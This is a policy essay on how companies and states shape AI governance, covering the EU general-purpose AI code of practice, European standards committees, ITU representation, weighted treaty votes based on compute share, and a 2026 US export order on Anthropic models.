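Whether a route empowers states or companies depends on more than who makes the final decision. Only states can vote on a treaty, and three companies control the plan for the Standards Authority. But before anyone votes on a hacking threshold, someone has to put hacking tests on the agenda, and someone has to write a draft that sets the threshold at 60 successes out of 100 rather than 40. Everyone involved also needs figures on what current models can do, and developers hold most of those.

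A membership list mostly shows who votes, but different parties can set the agenda, write the drafts and supply the information. A developer without a vote can still get the threshold it prefers if the delegates have no other figures to compare with its own. A government may also find that every draft it votes on leaves out the issue it cares about.

### Who wrote the EU's code of practice

The EU AI Act is binding, but it leaves many details for general-purpose models to a voluntary code of practice. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), based on internal documents and lobbying data, argues that technology companies had disproportionate access that year, often at the top level, and largely kept tougher requirements for foundation models out of the Act. The Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it isn't a neutral judge. If it's right, companies had major success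 in shaping the binding law before work on the voluntary code began.

The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the drafting plan. Nearly 1,000 participants joined an online opening session on 30 September 2024, and four working groups discussed the drafts. Participants could comment at meetings or in writing within two weeks. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from March 2025, contained two commitments for all providers of general-purpose models and 16 more for providers of the most advanced ones. The experts delivered the final text in July 2025.

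Model providers also had their own workshops in all four drafting rounds, where they could discuss the text directly with the chairs. The European Commission said this was because the code was mainly addressed to them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) traces the arrangement to the AI Act, which gives model providers a leading role and everyone else a supporting one.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with the campaign group LobbyControl, describes how this worked in practice. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the organisations reportedly invited to the provider workshops. About 350 other organisations could take part only in the working groups and plenaries. They submitted questions through an app, other participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. They couldn't unmute themselves and could react to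 speakers only with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop after the third draft. One participant said the organisers told them at that stage that only minor changes were still possible.

Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. They did outnumber developers, but an hour with the person drafting the text gives a participant more influence than a place among a thousand people responding with emojis.

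The investigators also traced one change from lobbying papers to the draft. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for large-scale illegal discrimination to become a risk that developers could choose whether to consider. The third draft moved it to the optional list. The final code names four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation), and discrimination isn't among them. It is harder to say whether the two companies caused the change. The chairs may have decided independently that discrimination isn't a systemic risk, which the Act defines as one specific to the most capable models.

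The Commission hired two consultancies and a think tank to support the process, and insiders told the investigators that these contractors reviewed or summarised written comments. Microsoft had chosen one of them, Wavestone, to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant. Kroet (*Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, 2025) reported that the two campaign groups planned to complain to the European Ombudsman. A professor of public management told the groups that such ties don't automatically create a conflict of interest. Still, anyone who summarises comments for busy drafters has some influence over what the drafters notice.

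Euronews (2025) reported that the US mission to the EU also lobbied against the code, in a letter to the Commission. American developers were therefore represented both in the workshops and by their government's diplomats.

Companies could also refuse to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argue that some officials had come to judge the code's success by whether big companies signed it, which let companies weaken the text by threatening not to sign. They add that, near the end, a few leading US companies had private meetings and exclusive access to the latest version. Meta said in February 2025 that it would not sign, months before the text was final.

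In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI but not Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. It noted that xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. *Regulating AI Agents* had counted 24 signatories in March. The Commission warns that its list may be out of date.

Refusing to sign the code didn't exempt Meta from the Act. It has to prove compliance some other way, which Nemitz and Oueslati expect to take considerably more work. Meta also gave up a place on the signatories' taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which discusses how to apply the code consistently. Companies that signed can still use those discussions to influence what the code means in practice.

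### Counting a standards committee

CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for systems the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Their joint committee, JTC 21, does not publish a list of members, and under its code of conduct, participants are not to reveal one another's affiliation without consent.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) found 143 people: those who mentioned the committee on LinkedIn, those whom other users clearly described as members, and a few more from sources such as conference profiles.

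| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Remainder | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55%. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones. But the Commission told the researchers that the committee had more than 200 experts, and the researchers couldn't confirm every claim of membership. The results may be biased toward consultants and corporate staff, who have more to gain from advertising committee work on LinkedIn than civil servants do, though the researchers saw no reason to assume a bias.

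The European Commission disputes this finding. It replied to the European Ombudsman, who had opened an inquiry after a complaint from the Observatory, by citing a questionnaire launched inside the committee in March 2025. According to the questionnaire, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Some of the gap between the two surveys may come from their categories, since a freelance consultant could count as an "independent" in one and a consultant in the other. The Commission has no official figures that could settle the dispute, because its officials can see which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

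Experts draft the standards, which national delegations then vote on. EU law gives trade unions, consumers, environmental groups and small businesses funded representation without a vote. But the small-business organisation leads the working group on risk management and quality management, so it has more influence over those drafts than many voting members. Outsiders can comment near the end through a public enquiry, which ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) says is open to stakeholders in any member country of the standards bodies.

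A large company with offices in five countries can join five national bodies and argue for the same position in each, which gives it something close to several votes. One expert told the Observatory about people from seven countries who all seemed to agree and turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. They have to present the position their national body agreed on, but they can help shape it. Much of this influence depends on sustained effort. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards.

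A company whose employee edits a standard may still not get the text it wants, though. A Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, and then became editor of the corresponding European project. An expert on both committees said American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt the ISO text. The Commission ruled it unsuitable. ISO understands risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Observatory says the dispute delayed the work by more than a year.

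They lost because a public authority could compare the draft with a statute and deny the draft legal effect. Nobody would have that power over the Standards Authority. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* reports that Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw want to give the Commission even more control, by having it preside over the rules for politically contested digital products instead of leaving them to standards bodies.

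### Votes at the ITU and seats on a UN commission

Developing countries are much better represented at the ITU. Biometric Update reports that 29 of the 42 state delegations (69%) at the June 2026 plenary of Study Group 17, which writes the ITU's security standards, came from World Bank client countries, a broad group that includes India and Brazil as well as some of the poorest states. All 17 delegations from Sub-Saharan Africa were in this group, whereas Kenya is the only African member of the safety institutes' network.

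Attendance doesn't show who wrote the proposals. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, reports that the study group's chair, Arnaud Taddei, works for Broadcom, an American chip and software company. A state-backed Chinese academy leads the ITU's work on testing AI models, and a new group on embodied AI (systems such as robots that act in the physical world) has Chinese leadership. The backers of a second new group, on the identity of AI agents, include Huawei, China Mobile, Thales and the French and South Korean governments. If most proposals come from sources like these, a delegation from a country with no AI company may spend its time amending them.

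Some of the people who know most about the technology have also stayed away from the ITU. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* links the departure of several important participants, including some major US companies, to criticism that ITU procedures were too weak to keep out poor or politically motivated proposals. Developing countries may therefore have more votes at the ITU but get less information there about frontier models.

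The ITU also helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission in July 2026. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, unveiled it with the ITU's secretary-general. The commission's 40 or so members include heads of state, UN leaders and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE. None come from civil society or academia, and an open letter objected that states and companies shouldn't shape AI governance alone.

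This new commission is meant to widen access to AI, build trust and narrow digital divides, and is modelled on a broadband commission from 2010. It can't make rules, so the people who were left out lost a chance to influence the agenda but didn't lose a vote. Stokel-Walker also notes that American companies take part, although neither the American nor the Chinese government does. One wouldn't expect Microsoft to have a seat on a UN body that the US government hasn't joined if treaties and the UN belonged to states and informal work to companies.

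### Why some countries' firms get their way

For their book *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed American and European companies about international product standards, mainly those of ISO and IEC. European companies more often learned about proposals early and more often got the changes they wanted, though American companies were hardly poorer or less skilled. Büthe and Mattli concluded that money and technical skill are not enough to explain success in a standards committee.

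Büthe and Mattli explain this by the fit between domestic and international institutions. Scholefield and colleagues note that each country has one ISO member, which may be a public or private body. A German company works through a single national body that learns of a proposal, passes it to the companies affected, settles their disagreements and sends one position to ISO. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations that coordinate only loosely, so an American company might learn of a draft late and then find other American companies arguing against it. Learning late is a disadvantage because a draft is easiest to change before others have invested in it.

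The advantage depends on the structure of the international body. In accounting, Büthe and Mattli found that the Americans did better because the United States had one strong standard-setter and Europe had many.

AI has complicated this, because a multinational with offices across Europe can now join the well-organised national bodies that once gave its European rivals an advantage, as Microsoft's role in three delegations shows. But the theory fits China's success at the ITU well. Taddei complained from the stage in July that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, whereas his Chinese colleagues had planned and organised themselves. A government that wants more influence over AI standards should get its companies, researchers and regulators to agree on a position before the meeting, though many small states don't have enough people to do that.

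### The chemical industry's part in a treaty

Companies can also greatly influence treaties. Governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention in Geneva and opened it for signature in 1993. They needed to inspect factories, because many chemicals used in weapons also have ordinary commercial uses, and few diplomats knew how a chemical plant worked. Industry associations advised the negotiators, and companies hosted trial inspections to find out what inspectors could learn without carrying off trade secrets.

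The convention reflects their concerns. It regulates chemicals with large commercial uses more lightly than those with few uses outside weapons, and it has an annex on protecting confidential information. The main American association then lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty, partly because it restricts trade in some chemicals with states that haven't joined.

Chemical companies had no vote in Geneva, but they influenced the drafting by supplying information that governments lacked, and their support later made ratification easier. An AI treaty would probably depend on developers in the same way. A government that wants to inspect a data centre needs to know what the logs look like, how engineers could disguise a training run, and how much an inspector could see without learning how to copy the model.

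The chemical industry accepted inspections that it could have fought, so I wouldn't call the result capture. But its choice was easier than frontier developers' would be, because most chemical companies didn't sell chemical weapons, and a ban meant paperwork and some loss of privacy for them. An AI treaty could restrict the main product of the companies advising on it, so negotiators would have more reason to doubt their advice.

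### From company policy to California law

Developers can also influence a law by writing a kind of document that legislators later require. This happened with safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. METR, a non-profit that tests models, helped to develop the idea of such frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which 16 companies each promised to publish one. The EU code includes a framework among its commitments for developers of the most advanced models, and California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, legally requires large developers to publish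 one.

The four texts can be compared on one clause: what happens when a model becomes too dangerous.

| Text | Who sets the threshold | What the developer must do if it can't control the risk | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 version | Anthropic | Pause until the required safeguards are ready | Anthropic |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Each company, with input from others, including its home government where appropriate | In the extreme case, not develop or deploy the model | Nobody |
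| EU code, 2025 | Each signatory, which must justify its choice | Not proceed unless it finds the risk acceptable | The AI Office, through the AI Act |
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Each large developer | Whatever its published framework promises | California's attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |

By 2026 a developer could face a penalty for ignoring its framework (last column), but it still chose the threshold (second column). Anthropic and the Seoul companies had promised to stop in some circumstances, and the EU code kept a version of that promise. California's SB 53 is weaker on this point, requiring only that a developer describe its approach and follow it.

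A developer's framework might promise extra safeguards for any model that succeeds in at least 60 of 100 simulated cyberattacks. If the developer releases a model that scores 65 and omits those safeguards, California can act. If it first raises the threshold to 70, it mainly has to publish the new framework and explain the change within 30 days. The public can see the change, which is better than the lack of disclosure in 2022, but nobody outside the company has to approve it.

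This looks like strong influence by developers over a statute, though some of it probably reflects legislators' ignorance as much as lobbying. Legislators didn't know which score was dangerous, and asking developers to commit themselves in public was a reasonable way to begin. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote before the legislature passed SB 53, drew more than 60 submissions on its draft, with academia, industry and civil society each contributing at least a quarter. Industry could have influence without dominating the comments because the basic document was one that developers had been writing for nearly two years.

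Standards bodies could also have a role under SB 53, which requires a developer to describe how its framework incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. If the Standards Authority publishes a hacking test, a developer could cite it as best practice under California law, even though no legislator had approved it.

### How trade law can favour a voluntary standard

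World Trade Organization (WTO) rules can also give a voluntary text legal weight. Under Article 2.4 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that writes a mandatory product rule must base it on a relevant international standard, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Under Article 2.5, a rule that follows the standard and serves an aim such as safety or national security is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

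Peru used Article 2.4 against the EU in a dispute about sardines. EU law allowed only one species to be sold as sardines, but a voluntary international food standard let sellers call other species sardines if they added a qualifying word, as in "Pacific sardines". In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled for Peru. It also held that a text can count as an international standard even if not all members of the body that adopted it agreed.

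Suppose ISO published a hacking test with a threshold of 60, and Australia then wrote a law with a threshold of 40. A state whose developer couldn't sell its model in Australia might complain to the WTO. It would have to show that the ISO threshold was an effective and appropriate way to achieve Australia's aim, and Australia could reply that models scoring 45 were already helping criminals. Australia might well win, but its officials would have to defend departing from a threshold they may have voted against. The EU could similarly defend rejecting ISO/IEC 42001, since a standard about risks to a company is a poor basis for a law about risks to the public.

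People who draft ISO standards may influence countries that never sent an expert. According to *Bias baked in*, a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired the ISO and IEC committee on AI, and corporate employees led many of its working groups. In the European work programme, seven ISO and IEC standards had a named editor, and six of those editors represented companies.

Two limits on the trade rule could be decisive for frontier AI. In 2012 the Appellate Body refused to treat an agreement on protecting dolphins from tuna fishing as an international standard, because countries could join only by invitation. The ten-member network of safety institutes and the industry's Standards Authority would probably fail on the same ground, whereas ISO and the ITU are much more likely to qualify. The trade rule also covers only goods. A robot with a model inside is a good, but a model that customers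 use over the internet looks more like a service, and the WTO's rules on services give international standards less weight.

### Whose amendments survive

Most of the evidence so far is counts of people, organisations and meetings. To find out whether treaties give states more power than informal routes do, researchers would need drafting histories showing every version of a text, each proposed change, who proposed it, whether it reached the final text, and the drafters' reasons. They could then compare how often companies' amendments reach the final text of a code of practice, a technical standard and a treaty.

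The EU code would be a good place to start. The Commission could publish the submissions on each draft and the minutes of the provider workshops. Readers could then see whether anyone besides Google and Microsoft asked the chairs to make discrimination an optional risk, and how the chairs replied.

JTC 21 would be harder to open up. The Commission told the Ombudsman that draft standards, minutes and experts' contributions aren't part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell the finished standards. The Observatory thinks the public interest should prevail because the standards will affect people's rights. A compromise might be to publish each comment with the type of organisation behind it, but not the expert's name.

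Amendment survival rates would still need careful interpretation. An amendment that corrects a technical mistake should survive no matter who proposed it, and fifty minor amendments might matter less than one that changes a threshold. A company whose policy became the first draft may need few amendments, so the history would have to start with the source of that draft. For SB 53, that means going back at least to the company policies of 2023.

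## Does equality among states survive when a few states host the developers?

Better drafting procedures would give small countries more say in an agreement's text, but no authority over a developer. A developer's host state can inspect its offices, block a release or stop the company from selling abroad. Other governments can do little except refuse to buy its products, even if they have the same vote as the United States or China, which host most frontier developers.

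### Standing, votes and influence

Article 2(1) of the UN Charter bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members". Each state has the same legal standing, and under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties or rights for a state outside it without that state's consent.

Consent protects states less than it seems to. Under Article 52 of the same convention, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by unlawful force, but the negotiators declined to add economic pressure. A government that joins an AI treaty only to avoid losing its supply of chips has therefore validly consented. UN members have also agreed in advance to carry out the Security Council's decisions. In 2004 the Council required every state to adopt laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups, and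 no parliament had to ratify the text. A similar resolution on AI could bind all 193 members, but the United States or China could veto it.

States with equal standing may have unequal votes, and even those with equal votes rarely have equal influence. The legal scholar Gerry Simpson similarly distinguishes three kinds of equality in *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004): equality before a court, in making law, and in the right to exist and choose a government. He thinks equality in making law has repeatedly given way to "legalised hegemony", in which a few great powers hold special legal rights that smaller states recognise. He traces this from the Congress of Vienna in 1815 to the founding of the UN in 1945, when many smaller states disliked the veto but accepted it because the great powers wouldn't join without it.

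Legalised hegemony gives strong states privileges but also limits them. The veto is written down and covers specified decisions, and the other members know about it when they join. A small state might prefer this to an arrangement in which a great power stays outside and accepts no rules.

### Treaties that rank their members

Several of the treaties that people cite as models for AI give some states more rights than others. They choose the privileged states in different ways:

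| Treaty | Who has the privilege | What it gives them |
|---|---|---|
| UN Charter | Five named states | Permanent Security Council seats and a veto |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | States that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 | Legal status as nuclear-weapon states, and a veto over amendments |
| Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | States "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy" | Seats on the Board without winning an election |
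| International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) | States with large merchant fleets | Extra weight when objecting to technical amendments |

The NPT has the harshest rule. Five states qualified as nuclear-weapon states by the cut-off date, and they promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections. An amendment needs a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's Board at the time. India first tested a device in 1974, after the cut-off, so it could join only as a state without nuclear weapons, and it has stayed out.

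The IAEA's rule can adjust because the outgoing Board designates members each year. It designates the ten most advanced members, plus the most advanced member in any of eight regions that the ten leave out. In practice this fills 13 of the 35 seats, and the General Conference elects the rest. Designated members have a reliable seat, but every Board member has one vote.

An AI agency could copy either rule. A treaty could give special status to any state hosting a developer that had trained a model above 10^26 FLOP before 2027. That would make the present hierarchy permanent, and a country that caught up in 2030 would be denied the status, as India was. A yearly list of the states "most advanced in AI" could change as countries caught up. The regional part of the IAEA's rule would also guarantee an African seat, whereas Kenya sits in the safety institutes' network because the other members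 wanted it there. Somebody would still have to decide which states are "most advanced", and the outgoing Board has an interest in that decision.

### Replacing ships with computing power

SOLAS deserves a closer look because its rule is numerical and could carry over to AI almost unchanged. Governments adopt most technical amendments by a two-thirds vote. An amendment then takes effect after a set period unless one of two groups objects in time:

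- more than a third of the parties, or
- parties whose combined merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage.

If either group is large enough, the amendment fails for all parties. Otherwise, it takes effect for every party except the states that objected.

No state can block an amendment alone, because even the three largest ship registers, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, each have well under half of the world's tonnage. The tonnage test makes sense because a safety rule that half the world's fleet ignored wouldn't make the sea much safer.

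Suppose that 150 states join an AI treaty with the same clause, except that it counts each state's share of the world's AI computing power instead of its ships. The technical body lowers the hacking threshold from 60 successes in 100 simulated attacks to 40, and states have a year to object. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production data to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China.

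1. The United States objects alone. It has 72% of the computing power, which is more than half, so the amendment fails for all 150 states.
2. China objects alone. It has about 10%, so the amendment takes effect for the other 149.
3. Every state except the United States objects on grounds of computing power. Together they have 28%, which isn't enough.
4. Fifty states with no large data centres object. A third of 150 is 50, and the rule requires more than a third, so they need one more.

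An American objection would therefore have the same effect as objections from 51 other states. It would also be more powerful than under the simple opt-out clause, which would let the other 149 states adopt the new threshold.

The result holds whether computing power is measured by location or by ownership. Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States hosted about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters, and China 15%. It also found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of computing power at the end of that year. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that by 2031 China will have around 15% of computing power, Europe 5% and the rest of the world outside the United States 11%.

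| Measure | United States | China | Could the US block alone at 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | About 10% | Yes |
| Clusters by location, May 2025 (Epoch AI) | About 75% | 15% | Yes |
| Held by five US companies, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | At least 71% | Not applicable | Yes |
| Projection for 2031 (Europe 2031) | About 69%, by subtraction | About 15% | Yes |

A drafter could try to fix this by raising the threshold from 50% to 75%. The United States would fall just short, on the 72% figure for its total share. But Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investors' newsletter that reproduces Epoch AI's figures, puts the American share of new supply at 60–63% a year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. If the United States keeps getting 78% of new supply, its total share will reach 75% once the world's total has doubled from its mid-2026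 level, since half the chips would be old supply at 72% and half new supply at 78%. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate it doubles in about seven months, so the United States would reach the 75% threshold early in 2027. With an 80% threshold, it would need a partner, most obviously China.

Counting chips is also much harder than counting ships, which have flags and certified tonnages. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip, but warns that no one can know the total within a tight range. That would be about 16% of Stanford HAI's world total of 17.1 million, though the two counts use different methods. Smuggling accounts for some of the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents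 had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, or around a third of the country's total. Under a weighted vote, China would have to admit to having the smuggled chips for them to count toward its share.

Who owns the chips also matters. SOLAS counts ships by flag, and most ships registered in Liberia belong to foreigners. If an AI treaty counted data centres by location, a small country could gain weight by letting Microsoft build there, whether or not it could tell what Microsoft was training. Dada's *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot* proposes raising Europe's share of the world's AI computing from 5% to 20% within five years, partly by attracting American companies. Even a 20% share would leave Europe far below what it would need to block a treaty.

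A hacking threshold won't change much if the state that hosts most frontier developers rejects it, so the treaty might as well give that state's objection more weight. This is the best argument for a weighted clause, and it also supports the one in SOLAS, the maritime safety treaty. But SOLAS weights objections by shipping tonnage, which spreads the power to block changes over several states that have to persuade one another. If the clause used computing power instead, one government could block every change alone.

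### Consensus in trade talks

Equal votes can hide the same imbalance. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the WTO, have made most decisions by consensus, meaning a proposal passes if no member present formally objects. On paper, this gives Barbados as much power as the United States.

*In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002), by the political scientist Richard Steinberg, examines how this worked. The United States and the European Community usually settled the main lines of a text first, then tested it with a few dozen countries in small meetings, and took it to the full membership late. Steinberg thinks the consensus rule was of some use to weaker members, because the drafters learned from their objections which parts would cause trouble and adjusted the package until it would pass. But weaker members had little influence over its aims. He also thinks the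 equal procedure made the result look more legitimate than the bargaining behind it.

His most striking example is the end of the Uruguay Round, the talks that created the WTO. Many developing countries disliked parts of the deal, especially the rules on patents and copyright. The Americans and Europeans put everything into a single agreement that countries had to accept whole. They then withdrew from the old GATT, which ended their promise to give other members the same tariffs as their most favoured trading partner. Nobody overrode any country's vote, but a country that refused the new agreement would have lost that promise in the two largest markets in the world.

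The host states could close an AI treaty in the same way. MIRI's draft and Belfield's plan would both deny advanced chips to outsiders to stop dangerous development. Denying chips would work just as well against a country that objected to another part of the text, such as MIRI's two-member Executive Council.

Steinberg's account doesn't fit every negotiation. At Cancún in 2003, groups of developing countries refused to start the talks the Europeans wanted on investment, competition and government procurement. WTO members dropped all three topics the next year. Refusal worked because the richer countries wanted something new and had no easy way to get it without the others, whereas in 1994 they could take away something the others already had.

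Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, did not sound hopeful about consensus on AI when she was asked in Geneva how to give the Global South more than "a performative seat at the table". Stokel-Walker reports that she replied that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible".

### 118 countries outside seven initiatives

Even if most countries do badly in treaties, they may not do better in informal groups. The usual evidence for this comes from a September 2024 report by the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI. *Governing AI for Humanity* counted the members of seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD principles, the G20 principles, the G7 ministers' statement and the declarations from the safety summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118, mostly in the Global South, took part in none.

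The number is accurate for what it measures but easy to misread. The advisory body counted only initiatives outside the UN, which left out texts that include nearly every country, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. It also counted membership in the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention alongside signatures on a short declaration, though the two give a country very different amounts of influence.

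The count is also out of date. Stauffacher still used it in the present tense in July 2026, citing the 2024 report. Since that report, about 60 countries have signed the closing statement of the February 2025 Paris summit, and 32 states have joined the Call for Control. A new count would probably be lower, but some of the drop would come from countries signing texts that others wrote. It would help to publish two numbers, one for countries that signed and another for countries that took part in the drafting.

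Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs have a more general explanation for counts like this one. In *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007), they argue that powerful states benefit when international law is spread over many narrow agreements. They describe four habits:

- Powerful states prefer many narrow agreements to one broad one, which stops weaker states from trading support on one subject for concessions on another.
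- They negotiate a text once and avoid permanent forums where weaker states could organise.
- They avoid creating courts or officials with much independence.
- They move to a different forum when the current one becomes too responsive to weaker states.

The first habit matters most for AI. Stauffacher's bargain, which exchanges technology for safety duties, requires states to negotiate both together. Currently, safety institutes discuss tests, ITU study groups discuss technical specifications, and governments arrange access to chips in bilateral deals. A country can't easily trade a useful ITU vote for computing power, and it may not have enough officials to follow all three sets of talks.

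Benvenisti and Downs present fragmentation as a strategy of powerful states, but in AI some of it has come from governments outside the main host states. Singapore proposed a new convention, Finland's president published the Call for Control, and France launched the Paris Call. These governments were trying to make progress while the main host states stayed away. Weaker states have also gained from a second forum. After developing countries lost the argument over drug patents in the Uruguay Round, they raised it in health and human-rights bodies, and in 2001 WTO members declared that the patent rules shouldn't stop governments from protecting public health.

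Defenders of small groups reply that a club can start small and open later, as the Basel Committee did. Central banks from a few rich countries set it up in 1974, and in 2009 it admitted Brazil, China, India and several others, which could then help write the next set of bank rules. But it took 35 years and a financial crisis that began in the founders' own banks to get them in. Joining late could matter more in AI than it did in banking, because the first test methods would already be in use and developers would already be building to them.

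### Eighteen days in June

The US Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 is the clearest case so far of a host state deciding for everyone else. The order, a private letter to Anthropic, required the company to get permission before letting any foreign national, in any country, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the order covered the company's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration that found a few minor software flaws, which it said other public models could also find.

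CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* shows that the US order did not require the 18-day general shutdown that followed.

None of this broke the rule of sovereign equality. A state may control what leaves its territory, and the order put no duty on France or Kenya. Nor did it favour allies over rivals. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) lists Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan among the countries the order covered. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that such measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, which gave Britain good information about the model but no vote on the order.

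Foreign users may have been lucky that Anthropic couldn't check nationality. American customers lost access too, so the US government had a domestic reason to settle quickly. If Anthropic had been able to cut off only foreigners, the pressure to lift the order would have come mostly from people who can't vote in American elections. A company that expects another such order has a reason to build a nationality check.

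The dispute ended after Anthropic's executives negotiated with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and other officials. Ghaffary and Eastland report that Lutnick wrote in a letter of 30 June that the company had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. People in every country that uses Claude could end up living with rules that one company and one government worked out between themselves. Access also returned unequally. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that Fable 5 went back to the public, but Mythos 5 only to approved American organisations.

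A treaty could have required the United States to give notice and reasons, or to keep a model running for foreign hospitals while officials investigated. The host states would surely insist on an exception for national security, as they did in trade law. Such an exception can still leave other states some protection. In 2019 a WTO panel held, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, that a state can't end a case simply by declaring that a measure concerns its security. The United States rejects this reading. So a treaty would have given Canada a legal argument and a place to make it, though probably only long after the models were available again.

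The statutory blocking power that Anthropic favours would be transparent and "grounded in technical facts", so it would protect developers better than a private letter does. It would do much less for foreign citizens unless the statute gave their governments a hearing.

### What other states can bargain with

The EU has the most obvious source of influence, since developers want access to its customers. Companies may follow EU rules everywhere because running two versions of a product costs more than running one, and other governments may copy the rules into their own laws. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect.

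Chatham House, the London think tank, says that the Brussels effect "has yet to materialize in AI". It finds that many governments which might have copied the EU have turned to softer rules, regional bodies or deals with Washington and Beijing. That is good evidence against the second part of Bradford's theory, that other governments copy EU rules. The first part, that companies follow EU rules worldwide, looks stronger, because most of the big American developers signed the EU's code of practice. A developer trains a model once, so if it runs an extra hacking test to satisfy Brussels, customers in Brazil benefit too. The effect should be weaker for rules about deployment, because a company can follow them in Europe alone, launch there late, or not launch there at all.

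The EU's power to shut out AI models gives it influence only if its threat to use that power is credible. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports the EU's own estimate that it relies on foreign providers for over 80% of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. European companies were still signing large cloud deals with Google in May, and they would be the first to complain if Brussels shut out a leading American model. Chatham House thinks that worry about losing access has already made middle powers less keen on strict rules, and the June order probably added to that worry.

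Europeans disagree about how to get out of this position. In statements that The Decoder collected, Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to build and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe couldn't match Fable 5 and would do better to secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by trade threats. Contracts would be quicker, but one with Anthropic wouldn't have kept Fable 5 running in June, because a company can't promise to disobey its own government. The US government would have to guarantee access itself. *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026) describes the underlying problem as a gap between Europe's authority to make rules and its capacity to build.

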